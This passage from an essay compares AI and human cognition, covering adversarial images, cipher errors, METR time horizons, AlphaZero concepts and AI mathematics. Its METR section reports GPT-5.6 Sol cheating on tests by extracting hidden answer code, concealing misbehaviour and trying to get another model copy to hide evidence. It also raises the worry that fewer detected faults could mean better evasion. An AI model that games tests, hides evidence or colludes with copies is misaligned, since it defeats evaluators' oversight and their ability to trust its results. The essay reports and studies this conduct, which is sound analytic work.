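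Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI, are more cautious. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic invited, they find strong evidence that models can report and reason with some of their representations, but only suggestive evidence that these form a single, unified stream. For example, the representations useful for arithmetic might have little to do with those useful for fiction, and might reach the rest of the network by different routes. Global workspace theory also describes separate specialised modules that the workspace connects, and Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found any.

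Butlin and colleagues also point out that the method selects patterns for their effect on later words, so the patterns' unusually wide effects aren't surprising. The method can miss concepts that don't correspond to a single word in the model's vocabulary, such as "sheepdog". If it does, the J-space may be only a rough outline of the real workspace, and estimates of its capacity could be wrong.

Nanda, who now works at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an openly available model, so those findings aren't confined to Claude. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example, concludes that the research doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

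### Predicting people without thinking like them

Some researchers train AI models to behave like people. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, introduced Centaur, a language model further trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. The choices came from 160 psychology experiments on topics including memory, learning and decision-making. After this training, the model's internal activity was more like the brain's than before.

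Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not seen in training better than existing psychological models did in almost every experiment. It also seemed to have learned something specific to people, because in a set of economic games it predicted 64% of human responses but only 35% of the responses of an artificial player with matched statistics.

Several cognitive scientists object that the AI model Centaur doesn't reproduce the processes behind human choices and that its results may not generalise (O'Grady, 2025, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*). Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes a later study's argument that Centaur may instead have learned patterns in the data. One way to check is to change the instructions of a familiar experiment so that people would choose differently. A model that had only learned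 the usual answers would keep giving them.

The critics are right that accurate prediction doesn't establish a shared mechanism. The Centaur researchers examined an experiment in which people chose between two products using expert ratings. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and a simpler model got wrong, and used these to improve the simpler model until it predicted as well as Centaur. The improved model is a short formula and Centaur is a large neural network, so at most one of them can work as people do.

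Centaur can still be useful to psychologists, since it showed them where the simpler model was failing. To find out whether it thinks as people do, they would have to look inside it or find cases where two mechanisms give different answers. For example, a pupil who forgets to carry the 1 in 36 + 59 gets 85, and so would Claude 3.5 Haiku if its rough estimate came out at 88. But forgetting to carry always makes the answer too low, and it can't happen in 32 + 45, where there is nothing to carry. A bad estimate could make the model's answer ten too high or ten too low in either sum.

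## Errors and discoveries that humans would not make

Researchers have looked for mistakes that machines make and people wouldn't, across many kinds of tasks. They have also studied machines' successes, since a machine that thinks differently from people might find things people have missed.

### Patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. For example, a network may label an altered photograph of a dog as a cat, even though it still looks like a dog to people.

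Tiny changes can have this effect because they add up. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights are all the same size but some are positive and some negative. The effects of random changes to the numbers mostly cancel out. If an attacker instead chooses every change so that it pushes the total the same way, changes of the same size have about √3,072, or 55, times as much effect.

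This doesn't explain why a network would pay attention to such small details. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the details are real clues to what a picture shows. They tested the idea on small photographs in ten categories:

1. They took a photograph, say of a dog, and picked another category at random, say "cat".
2. They altered the photograph slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat. To a person it still looked like a dog.
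3. They labelled it "cat" and treated the other training pictures in the same way, so that the whole collection looked mislabelled.
4. They trained a new network on this collection alone, and tested it on normal photographs with the correct labels.

The new network scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original photographs. If the alterations had been meaningless, it would have scored about 10%, the same as guessing. In a harder version, each category always got the same wrong label, so every photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat". A network that relied on the visible shape of a dog would then have called real dogs cats, but the network trained on these labels still scored 43.7%.

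The alterations must therefore have added something typical of real cats that people can't see. Developers train a classifier only to be accurate, so nothing in its training favors an ear over a faint pattern in the pixels as a clue. Ilyas and colleagues also use this to explain why an image that fools one network often fools another trained separately. Both networks have probably learned the same clues.

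Not every adversarial image works this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran made some that teach a new network nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one particular network. People can also sometimes notice the clues. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the computer's labels at well above chance for most of the adversarial images.

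A clue can also help a network identify cats without having much to do with cats. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so if the cat pictures shared some quirk of lighting or compression, a network could use it in both sets. That network might fail on cats photographed elsewhere.

### Errors that depend on how probable the answer is

Some odd errors of language models result from their training. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is probable text, even in tasks where probability is irrelevant. They compared this effect with human back pain, which comes partly from walking upright on a spine that evolved for four legs.

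One of their tasks was a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. Another was Pig Latin, a children's word game that rearranges the letters of each word. GPT-4's accuracy varied a great deal:

| Task | Easier condition | Harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Probable answer: 51% | Improbable answer: 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Probable answer: 97% | Improbable answer: 53% |
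| Encode a sentence in a shift cipher | Probable input: 21% | Improbable input: 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Common version: 42% | Rare version: 23% |

GPT-4 correctly decoded the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when each letter was shifted 13 places in the alphabet. With a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The rule is equally simple in both cases, but a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in text on the internet.

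Bayes' rule suggests how a model decoding a message could choose a common word over the correct, unusual one. Suppose the model's imperfect decoding favours the unusual word by 3 to 1, but the common word is 20 times as likely in ordinary text. The combined odds then favour the common word by almost 7 to 1. If the decoding were perfect, the coded message would rule out every wrong answer, and the frequency of each word wouldn't matter.

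People use probability in a similar way when they read bad handwriting. But someone stuck on a cipher would probably leave gaps or write gibberish rather than a fluent sentence about something else.

A year later the same team tested the reasoning model o1-preview. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It did nearly as well on rare tasks as on common ones until the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when all the words in a list began with the same letter, it sorted them into alphabetical order better than into reverse order. It formed acronyms from second letters almost perfectly, but used far more reasoning text than it did for first letters.

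*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) measured how far models can count before they go wrong. One frontier model could count up to 89 repetitions of the letter *a* when they were separated by commas, but only up to 19 when they were separated by section signs (§). Turning on reasoning in 77 models did not change the median limit, although it typically used 224 times as much text.

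*Beyond Memorization* (2026) asked models to design simple machines that accept some strings of symbols and reject others. The models got a familiar kind of problem right every time, but all failed when the problem combined familiar rules in a new way. GPT-5.1 made similar mistakes. These results show that form and familiarity still matter. Neither study repeated the cipher test, so they don't show how much the probability of the answer affects the best current models.

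### Whether people and models miss the same questions

Two students who both score 80% may have missed entirely different questions. Researchers measure this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of questions that both got right or both got wrong, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share we would expect if their mistakes were unrelated. For the two students, *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If their results match on 84% of the questions, κ is 0.5. A κ of 1 would mean they missed exactly the same questions.

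How closely AI mistakes resemble human ones depends heavily on the task. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) compared how models and people group shapes by eye. GPT-5's agreement with people was 0.470, close to the human ceiling of 0.489. Most of the other models scored lower, and one common type of image classifier scored only 0.218. On distorted photographs, *LAION-C* (2025) found agreement with people between 0.15 and 0.45. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) reports that people's errors on such pictures resemble other people's errors more closely than almost any model's errors do.

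The gap is wider when the task is to find answers in a large collection of documents. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) gave people and AI agents the same 500 questions. Their overall accuracy was similar, but agreement (κ) between the people and each agent was only 0.06 to 0.24, compared with about 0.4 to 0.6 between models of similar ability. Where people failed and a model succeeded, the people had usually misunderstood what they read. The model's failures came from not finding the right passage as often as from misunderstanding.

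The largest gap between people and AI models is in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which contains visual tasks such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, GPT-5.5 scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. In word puzzles, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of 43 Dutch puzzles that none of three human judgments got right, according to *The Shared Word* (2026). The researchers reviewed those puzzles by hand and found no single reason why the model did better.

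Even so, models in the Dutch study generally did better on puzzles that more people solved. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) cites an earlier finding that models also misread certain "garden path" sentences much as people do. In a sentence like "While the cook washed the dog barked", many readers briefly think the cook is washing the dog.

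Kappa can make the most accurate models look less human than they are. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) explains that a model's kappa with people must approach zero as its accuracy approaches 100%. If people get 72% of questions right and a model gets 99%, kappa can't exceed about 0.05, even if people also missed every question the model missed. Looking directly at the few mistakes such a model makes is more informative.

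### Whether models fail together

Models from different companies often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models agreed when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between accurate models, so models seem to be converging on the same mistakes as they improve. It was also substantially higher between models from the same developer.

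Vision-language models make systematic errors. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models had to follow tangled paths and list eight colours in order. When the same model failed twice on the same picture, it gave an identical wrong list in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. Random errors would almost never match so exactly.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. If *n* equally accurate forecasters have errors with a correlation of *r*, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging

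$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. Three models at 0.77 are worth about 1.2 forecasters, and three people at 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

That comparison probably exaggerates how much the models think alike. The errors of two perfect forecasters would have a correlation of 1, because if something with a 20% chance happens, both miss by 80 percentage points. Part of the 0.77 therefore reflects errors that no forecaster could have avoided. The human figures also come from a different study, and a fair test would give people and models the same questions.

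### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators, who came to see it as an exceptionally strong new idea. The move is still the standard example of a machine finding something that people had overlooked in a game they had studied for centuries, but a single move doesn't show whether people can learn the idea behind it.

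Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested this in chess. AlphaZero had taught itself the game without seeing any human play. The researchers looked for concepts inside its network by comparing the sequences of moves it preferred with those it considered and rejected. They represented a concept as a list of numbers, *v*, such that

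$$v \cdot z^{+} \ge v \cdot z^{-}$$

where *z*⁺ is the network's activity at a position in a preferred sequence and *z*⁻ its activity at the matching position in a rejected one. In other words, the concept is more present in the plan AlphaZero chose. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.) Many lists would satisfy these conditions, so the researchers favoured simple ones, with most of the numbers at zero.

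The researchers then filtered the concepts twice. A concept had to be teachable, meaning examples of it helped another AI system play similar positions better. It also had to be new, meaning the researchers could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games.

Four grandmasters, including current and former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or explanations for the concepts.

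| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further to provoke a pawn move, planning to retreat it to the grandmaster's square. This seems to waste time, but the pawn move weakens the opposing king just enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. A grandmaster described an idea in another puzzle as "not natural".

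The study is small, and the result is less certain than the paper suggests. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the spread of results across concepts implies a standard error of at least 0.3. Even with that larger error, the gain would be unlikely to arise by chance.

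A bigger problem is that the study had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues accept that the players may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general. Researchers could check this by showing other grandmasters equally strange moves based on unrelated concepts. But the scores may also understate what the players learned. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the final round and then chose a different one.

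The experiment is good evidence that people can learn some unfamiliar ideas from a machine, even without a description in words. Deutsch, who thinks people can understand anything that has an explanation, would expect that. But the experiment doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn, because the researchers had already removed any concept that another AI system couldn't learn from examples. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, so the grandmasters already shared some of its understanding of the game.

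### Whether AI mathematics is original

Open problems in mathematics are a harder test of originality than a benchmark such as FrontierMath, whose designers already know the answers. It can be hard, though, to establish that a problem is still open. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had only found existing papers that solved them, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

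The claims of 2026 are much stronger. In May OpenAI shared an AI-generated disproof of an Erdős conjecture about distances between points. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all produced by an unreleased model. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

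The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. Those points, called zeros, control how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. The hypothesis implies that no zero has a real part above 1/2, and the new paper claims that none has a real part above 7/8. If this is right, the standard estimate of the number of primes below 10¹⁶ is off by at most about 10¹⁴, apart from smaller factors. The full hypothesis would reduce that to about 10⁸. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that for a human "it would be an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked".

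Much of the work still needs checking. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that only 127 of the 372 problems come with code that lets a computer verify the logic. *AI causes uproar in mathematics* (Tom's Hardware) gives 300 formalised results, perhaps because one problem can have several. Three manuscripts have been withdrawn, leaving 719 (*New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi, 2026). OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the release, but the group hasn't endorsed the findings (*OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, IBTimes Australia).

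Researchers who read some of the papers found results that others had already proved and explanations that made no sense. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) describes a senior colleague of the writer who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

A proof can be correct and important without containing an unfamiliar idea. The model solved about 9% of the problems it tried. A mathematician with the same success rate who attempted 40 problems in a career would solve about four, and nobody would take that as evidence of an alien way of thinking. A system that can draw on the methods of every field and work without fatigue could get hundreds of results by applying known methods to problems where no one had tried them. This explanation is less convincing for the Riemann result, because generations of specialists have worked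 on that problem.

Mathematicians haven't yet reached a verdict on the methods. Kontorovich's praise was for what the paper proves. After OpenAI announced a solution to another famous problem in September, but before the October papers came out, 28 winners of the Fields Medal warned that AI companies risked closing off lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, had predicted in June that people would do the creative parts of large projects and AI most of the technical work (quoted in Willison, 2026).

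Two mathematicians who had been working on the same problem alleged that OpenAI's September result drew on their work, which OpenAI denies. Outsiders can't tell from a finished proof whose ideas it used, and OpenAI has published the model's reasoning for only ten of the October problems.

One sign that a proof contains a new idea would be that mathematicians could use the idea on other problems, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's plans. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the disproof from May has already inspired further work. It will probably take years to find out whether the October papers contain ideas that can be reused this way.

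### Missing understanding or a different skill

When GPT-4 wrongly decodes a message as a remark about the apocalypse, it may have memorised common examples of the cipher without ever understanding it. Or it may understand the rule but be unable to apply it reliably, because its training makes it favour probable sentences. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's "strange intelligence" fits the second explanation. People have similar lapses, as when a proofreader who knows how to spell misses a repeated word.

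To tell whether a model knows a rule or has only memorised common cases, researchers would have to change the form of a task and its underlying rule separately. In the cipher task, they could keep the rule and have the model write each decoded letter on its own line with its position in the alphabet, which should reduce its bias towards probable sentences. If it then did equally well on probable and improbable text, it must have had the rule all along. They could also keep this format and change the rule, for example by shifting every other letter backwards. A model that had only memorised common ciphers would fail even with the clearer layout. People should take the same tests, because a change of form can hurt their performance too, as it does when they read upside down.

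The evidence is mixed on whether the models have these skills but fail to use them. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that giving older models a written strategy improved their decoding most for uncommon shifts, possibly because the strategy included what to do at the end of the alphabet. This suggests the models had part of the skill and needed help using it. But o1-preview still did worse on improbable text, even though it could write out as many steps as it needed. In the counting task, changing only the punctuation lowered a model's limit, which would be unlikely if the model had a firm grasp of counting.

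Ilyas and colleagues tested this more directly for images by training a new model on only the strange answers. The model got better at the real task, so those answers contained information about cats and dogs. The grandmasters also seem to have improved by studying moves that had looked wrong to them. GPT-4's sentence about the apocalypse, by contrast, would teach a student nothing about ciphers.

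## How human comparisons mislead forecasts of AI

To predict what someone else will do, people usually imagine themselves in that person's place. In a 2006 draft of his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky explained why this works. Suppose an ability requires ten genes working together, and half the population carries each gene. If people inherit the genes independently, only one person in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 will have all ten. Natural selection can hardly build a complex ability from genes that so rarely occur together, so complex abilities come to depend on genes nearly everyone has. That makes people's own reactions a fair guide to other people's.

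Human intuitions about other minds are a poor guide to a machine that doesn't share our evolutionary inheritance, but Yudkowsky argues that people rely on them anyway without noticing. He cites a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil, whose participants firmly believed that God could be everywhere at once. When they retold stories about God, they described him as being in one place and doing one thing after another. Another group heard the same stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered the whole Earth. They made the same mistake, though to a lesser degree.

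Human comparisons can mislead experts too. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human terms for language models are common and spreading. They accept that the assumptions behind these terms are often useful, but think some hold research back, such as the assumption that a model has to reason in ordinary language.

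None of this shows that the resulting forecasts are wrong. To find out, we have to check particular inferences from people to machines against what happened.

### Hard for people, hard for machines

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to get computers to match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but hard or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving. He attributed this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution, which has refined sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years. Abstract reasoning is so recent that we are bad at it, which is why it feels hard.

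The paradox still holds for much physical and visual work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended this measure from software to other areas, including self-driving and visual computer use. In its summary of the results, METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, while those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models saw poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

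A gap of 40 to 100 times is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If horizons keep doubling every seven months, visual computer use would be only three to four years behind software. That assumes both improve at the same rate, which they may not.

Anyone who treated Moravec's paradox as a rule would have made mistakes too. Recognising objects is an ancient ability, yet image classifiers matched a trained annotator by 2015. The supply of examples and the ease of checking answers seem to predict AI progress better than how hard a task is for humans or how long ago the ability evolved. The internet has many labelled photographs but few recordings of what people feel in their hands when they pick up a cup.

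### Long tasks and short ones

When a person succeeds at long tasks, we can usually infer that they are reliable on short ones. An accountant who can prepare a company's annual accounts, for example, will seldom fail to add up a receipt. METR's time horizons show why the same inference is risky with machines.

METR has about 230 tasks, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. It times skilled people on them, or estimates the time if nobody has completed a task, and typically gives each model eight attempts. It then fits a curve for the chance that the model succeeds at a task of length *t*:

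$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, known as its 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers:

$$h \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest METR had published at the time, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures imply a β of about 0.58, from which we can work out the rest of the curve:

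| Length of task for a person | Chance that Opus 4.5 succeeds, on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 10 minutes | 88% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

On this curve, the model fails about one in 28 one-minute tasks. METR mentions research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks only once in 100 to 200 attempts. Which of two models has the longer time horizon can also depend on the success rate used. According to METR's announcement, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an 80% horizon of 32 minutes, longer than Opus 4.5's, but a shorter 50% horizon.

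Some of the gap between 27 minutes and nearly five hours comes from the formula. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, and the same curve determines both the 50% and 80% horizons. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) took Claude Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better.

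Other reasonable curves raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%. Doubling Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would bring it to 54 minutes, still far below its 50% horizon. The 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon is wide, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

Some jobs are worth handing to a machine only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time. The fitted curve would put the 98% horizon for Opus 4.5 at about 22 seconds, but that figure is unreliable. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 very different tasks of each length, almost none of them faulty.

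### When a model cheats

A time horizon also assumes that a model which passes a task has done the work. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In June 2026 METR (2026) reported that it had caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's 50% horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts:

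| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond METR's reliable range |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a 20-hour task, succeeds honestly in three, fails in three and cheats in the other four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if we discard those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Based on this task alone, its 50% horizon would be below, exactly or above 20 hours, respectively. METR has few long tasks and none over 30 hours, so a few such results can move the end of the curve a long way.

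METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, which may understate what a model could do, since it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied.

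### Exams and jobs

A person who passes the bar exam can usually do much of the legal work that the exam doesn't cover, such as noticing that a client is confused or dropping an argument that isn't working. As with IQ tests, we can't assume the same of a machine that passes.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems can do a researcher's whole job. AI agents had already beaten human experts at narrower research tasks that could be scored automatically, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results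 as if reviewing for a conference.

The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments, repairing crashing machines and producing complete papers. But on a scale from 1 to 6, the two papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections. One agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, but after quick positive results with the first, it ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. Both agents tried good ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave them up when they failed. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them before review.

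The agents' AI reviewer rejected every draft and pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found. A human researcher with such reviews might have started again, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written them and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and his co-author Narayanan have long doubted that AI will advance explosively, so they have a stake in the result. But repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, and Kirgis and colleagues have published the reviews so that others can check them. The result shows that those agents could not yet do this job, but not how long that will remain true. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

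### Human level as a stopping point

When an interviewer asked Garry Kasparov in 1989 whether a computer would ever be world chess champion, he replied "Ridiculous!" and said that no machine would ever beat him. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts that in 1996 Deep Blue offered him a pawn in a way he had thought no computer would, because the advantage lay too far ahead for a machine to see. He still won the match and concluded that Deep Blue's intelligence was too inflexible to trouble him for a few years, but he lost to it the following year.

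According to the page, Kasparov's mistake was expecting a machine to play like a person without intuition. Deep Blue had no intuition, but it searched so many positions that it found moves people need intuition to find. Its successors passed the highest human rating, and their progress did not slow there.

In his chapter, Yudkowsky compares differences in intelligence between people to "millimeter height differences among a species of giants", an idea he later illustrated with a drawing of the village idiot and Einstein. *An anthropomorphic AI dilemma* adds that even if an AI worked very much like a human inside, its owners could scale it by giving it more hardware or running more copies, which nobody can do with a person.

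More careful arguments for a limit near the human level, such as Chollet's, are about learning and don't assume that the best person marks the limit. Scores can also level off near human performance for reasons unrelated to the machine's ability. Suppose doctors label a set of X-rays and get 5% of the labels wrong at random. A program that diagnosed every patient correctly would agree with only 95% of the labels. A forecaster who looked only at the scores would see progress stop at 95%, the doctors' own accuracy.

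### Human motives

Pulp science-fiction magazines used to show giant insects carrying off women in torn dresses. Yudkowsky doubts that the artists had a theory about what insects find attractive. They found the women attractive and took attractiveness to be a property of the women themselves. An insect that likes hard shells has no reason to redesign itself to prefer soft skin, though an artist might have argued that an advanced insect would.

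Comparisons with humans can also mislead people into expecting a machine to be kind, when intelligence alone may not give it a motive to be kind (the orthogonality thesis). Forecasts that a machine will be hostile need evidence too. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone, but they reject the argument that machines will take revenge for years of unpaid work, because it assumes that machines would resent the work as humans would.

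Recent AI behaviour doesn't fit a single human character. METR says that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and that incidents reported by OpenAI included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. This looks like the behaviour of a guilty employee. But Kirgis and colleagues found no significant sign that the agents they studied exaggerated results, as an ambitious researcher might be tempted to do. Those agents started with marketable claims and dropped them when the data didn't support them.

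A language model could still have human-like motives, since it may portray a character it learned from human writing (the persona selection model). But training that rewards passing tests could also lead a model to conceal things without portraying a character who feels guilty. These explanations lead to different forecasts. If the model is imitating a dishonest person, examples of honest characters might help, but if it is repeating whatever earned a reward, developers would need to change the rewards.

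Comparing AI with people can also mislead when an AI's behaviour improves. METR says it might become *more* concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Most managers, by contrast, would be relieved if an employee with a record of cheating stopped getting caught. METR is somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI detected and reported it. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

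### Competence in an unfamiliar form

Treating the human mind as the standard can also make forecasters underrate machines. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two forms of this error. "Auxiliary oversight" means taking a failure as proof that a model lacks an ability when something else caused the failure. "Mechanistic chauvinism" means refusing to credit a model with an ability because it does the task differently from a person.

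Comparisons between people and AI can mislead when the two are tested under different conditions. In one case, researchers found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models were given only the test. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

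In other cases, the model fails because it can't do enough computation before it answers. A language model that has to answer at once can do only a fixed amount, and theorists have shown that many step-by-step problems need more. The same model may succeed if it can write out its reasoning, so someone who saw only its instant answers might wrongly conclude that it couldn't solve the problem.

To illustrate the second error, Millière and Rathkopf imagine a model that adds numbers differently from people, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. The model can add if its method works on new sums, however odd that method looks, but not in any useful sense if it has only memorised a huge table of sums.

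These distinctions could make claims about AI impossible to refute, since a defender can always blame a failure on some outside obstacle. Millière and Rathkopf require evidence that the obstacle lowers performance and that it is separate from the ability in question. But it can be hard to tell whether the two are separate. In one dispute, models did badly at analogies in a rearranged alphabet. Critics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy, while defenders answered that the task also required counting, which the models were bad at.

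The reason a model fails at analogies matters a great deal to a forecaster, though not to a business that needs the analogies, which gets wrong answers either way. If the only obstacle is counting, developers can fix it by giving the model a calculator, and performance may jump within weeks. If the model has no general grasp of analogy, the next version may fail as well.

### How forecasters have fared

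The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. If so, thinking of machines as people is only one possible reason. The experts may instead have extended an old trend that then sped up, or avoided bold forecasts for fear of looking foolish if they were wrong.

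One way to tell these explanations apart would be to sort the questions by how hard the tasks are for people. If forecasters judge difficulty for AI by difficulty for people, they should underestimate progress on advanced mathematics and overestimate it on tasks a child can do, such as following tangled lines. General caution would make their forecasts too low on both.

Kirgis and colleagues collected predictions of how the agents would do from twelve collaborators who hadn't yet seen any results. Of the 11 who answered a question about the engineering, nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, which didn't happen. Half expected the agents to review their own work productively, which they didn't do. The median forecast was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. The respondents therefore underrated the agents' technical work and, in many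 cases, overrated their judgment. Forecasters would make these errors if they judged tasks by how hard they are for humans, but twelve people forecasting one experiment are too few to establish the pattern.

### The brain as a yardstick

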